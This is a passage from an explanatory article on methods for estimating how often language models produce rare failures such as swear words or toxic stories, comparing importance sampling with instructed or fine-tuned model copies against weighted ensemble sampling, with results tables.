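On one task, the user asked what "get sandbagged" means, and the feature was a particular swear word. The original model used that word in about one answer in 18,000.

| Source of the failures | Model runs needed to build it | Coverage gap | Realism gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy trained further on natural failures | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Original model with an added instruction, chosen from a large pool | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
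| Modified copy, using a version of Angell and colleagues' method | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 25 corresponds to a typical ratio of about 70 billion. The coverage score has a ceiling of 50.

The sample answers suggest why the added instruction worked so badly. In a natural failure, the model explained the phrase as usual but happened to use the swear word in a comparison. With the added instruction, it opened by swearing at the user. The model misbehaves under an instruction because it was told to, whereas natural failures can occur in the course of answering the question. A developer who studied only the induced failures might fix a problem that users would hardly ever encounter and miss the failures that occur in ordinary use.

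The mismatch also makes the estimated rate too low in most samples. Induced failures get tiny weights because the original model would almost never produce them. Natural failures would get very large weights, but the instructed model hardly ever produces them. This happened with model B, whose natural failures accounted for most of its true failure rate but were usually missing from the sample.

The number of draws needed for an accurate estimate is roughly e raised to the coverage gap, divided by the share of draws that fail. A gap of 25.1 therefore requires at least 80 billion draws. Plain sampling produces a natural failure about once in 18,000 draws, so importance sampling with this instruction would need far more draws than plain sampling.

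Across the 21 tasks, no method was faithful while needing few model runs. Instructions and modified copies stopped improving after about 100,000 runs. Training on natural failures kept improving and matched them at about a million runs, but the evaluator must first find many natural failures. Almost none of the more elaborate training methods from earlier research did better with the same number of runs.

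Xun and colleagues also used each source to estimate the failure probability from 960 draws. The estimates from the best instructions were off by an average factor of about 20 to 90. Those from the copies trained on natural failures were off by an average factor of about four at the largest budget, or slightly over three when they blended the copy with the original. Sources with a large coverage gap mostly gave estimates that were too low.

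Training such a copy makes little sense if the evaluator wants only the rate. In the largest budget of roughly four million runs, about three quarters are plain sampling. Even on the rarest task, those runs produce about 30 natural failures, and counting them gives the rate with a standard error of about 18% of the rate itself. The trained copy is more useful for producing many more examples to study.

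These results look worse for importance sampling than Angell and colleagues' do, and the kind of failure may explain part of the difference. Harmful answers to harmful requests depend mainly on one thing, whether the model refuses. A copy that refuses less often may therefore give much the same harmful answers as the original would, but a stray swear word has no such single cause. On nine of the 21 tasks, Xun and colleagues' version of the method produced the feature in fewer than 10% of answers. Whether it reached 10% depended more on which feature was tested than on how rare that feature was.

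The benchmark model is very small and its answers stop at 50 tokens, but the mismatch was also large in tests on two models with about 30 billion parameters. It was even larger on the small model when answers ran to 2,048 tokens and the failures were more serious, such as encouraging suicide. The copy has more chances to diverge from the original in longer answers.

### Weighted ensembles

Another way to find rare failures is to sample only from the original model but spend more effort on answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (October 2026) adapted this method from physics in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. It works like stratified sampling, except that it sorts answers into groups while the model is still writing them.

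Suppose the model starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, 98 look harmless and two look risky. The program continues 50 answers from each group, copying the risky ones and dropping some of the harmless ones. Each group keeps its total weight, so every risky answer has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. If five of the 50 risky answers end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure probability is 0.002. In practice, the program regroups the answers several times before they are finished.

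The estimate is unbiased however the program groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it less precise. Liu and colleagues got the best results when they grouped answers by the model's internal state at first, then by a harm score once there was enough text to judge.

The researchers tested the method on a small story-writing model with a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. They gave each method a budget of 14,336 samples and ran it 40 times.

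| | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| Weighted ensemble, harm score only | 1.86 | 4.79 |
| Weighted ensemble, random grouping | 2.14 | 7.00 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 |

Plain sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of about 2.9. The best weighted ensemble is about as precise as plain sampling with twice as many samples, while the other three methods do worse than plain sampling. Even with the best grouping, the error in a single run is typically larger than the probability being estimated.

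The method also came closer to the reference rate than Angell and colleagues' method did on each of three harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. But for two of the requests, the failure probability was around 3% to 4%, and the method's estimates varied between runs about as much as plain sampling's would. It showed an advantage over plain sampling only on the third request, which had a failure probability of 0.25%, and that comparison rests on five runs.

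An evaluator can also reuse the samples if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues first counted only stories above a high toxicity threshold as failures, then lowered the threshold without drawing new samples. This raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. The reused weighted ensemble gave an estimate of 28.5, compared with 12.1 for Angell and colleagues' method. In that method, the copy of the model had been tuned to produce the most toxic stories, so it rarely produced the milder ones that now counted as failures.

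A weighted ensemble estimates f(x) for one prompt at a time. To get a failure rate for real use, an evaluator still has to average these estimates over many prompts, weighting each prompt by how often people send it.
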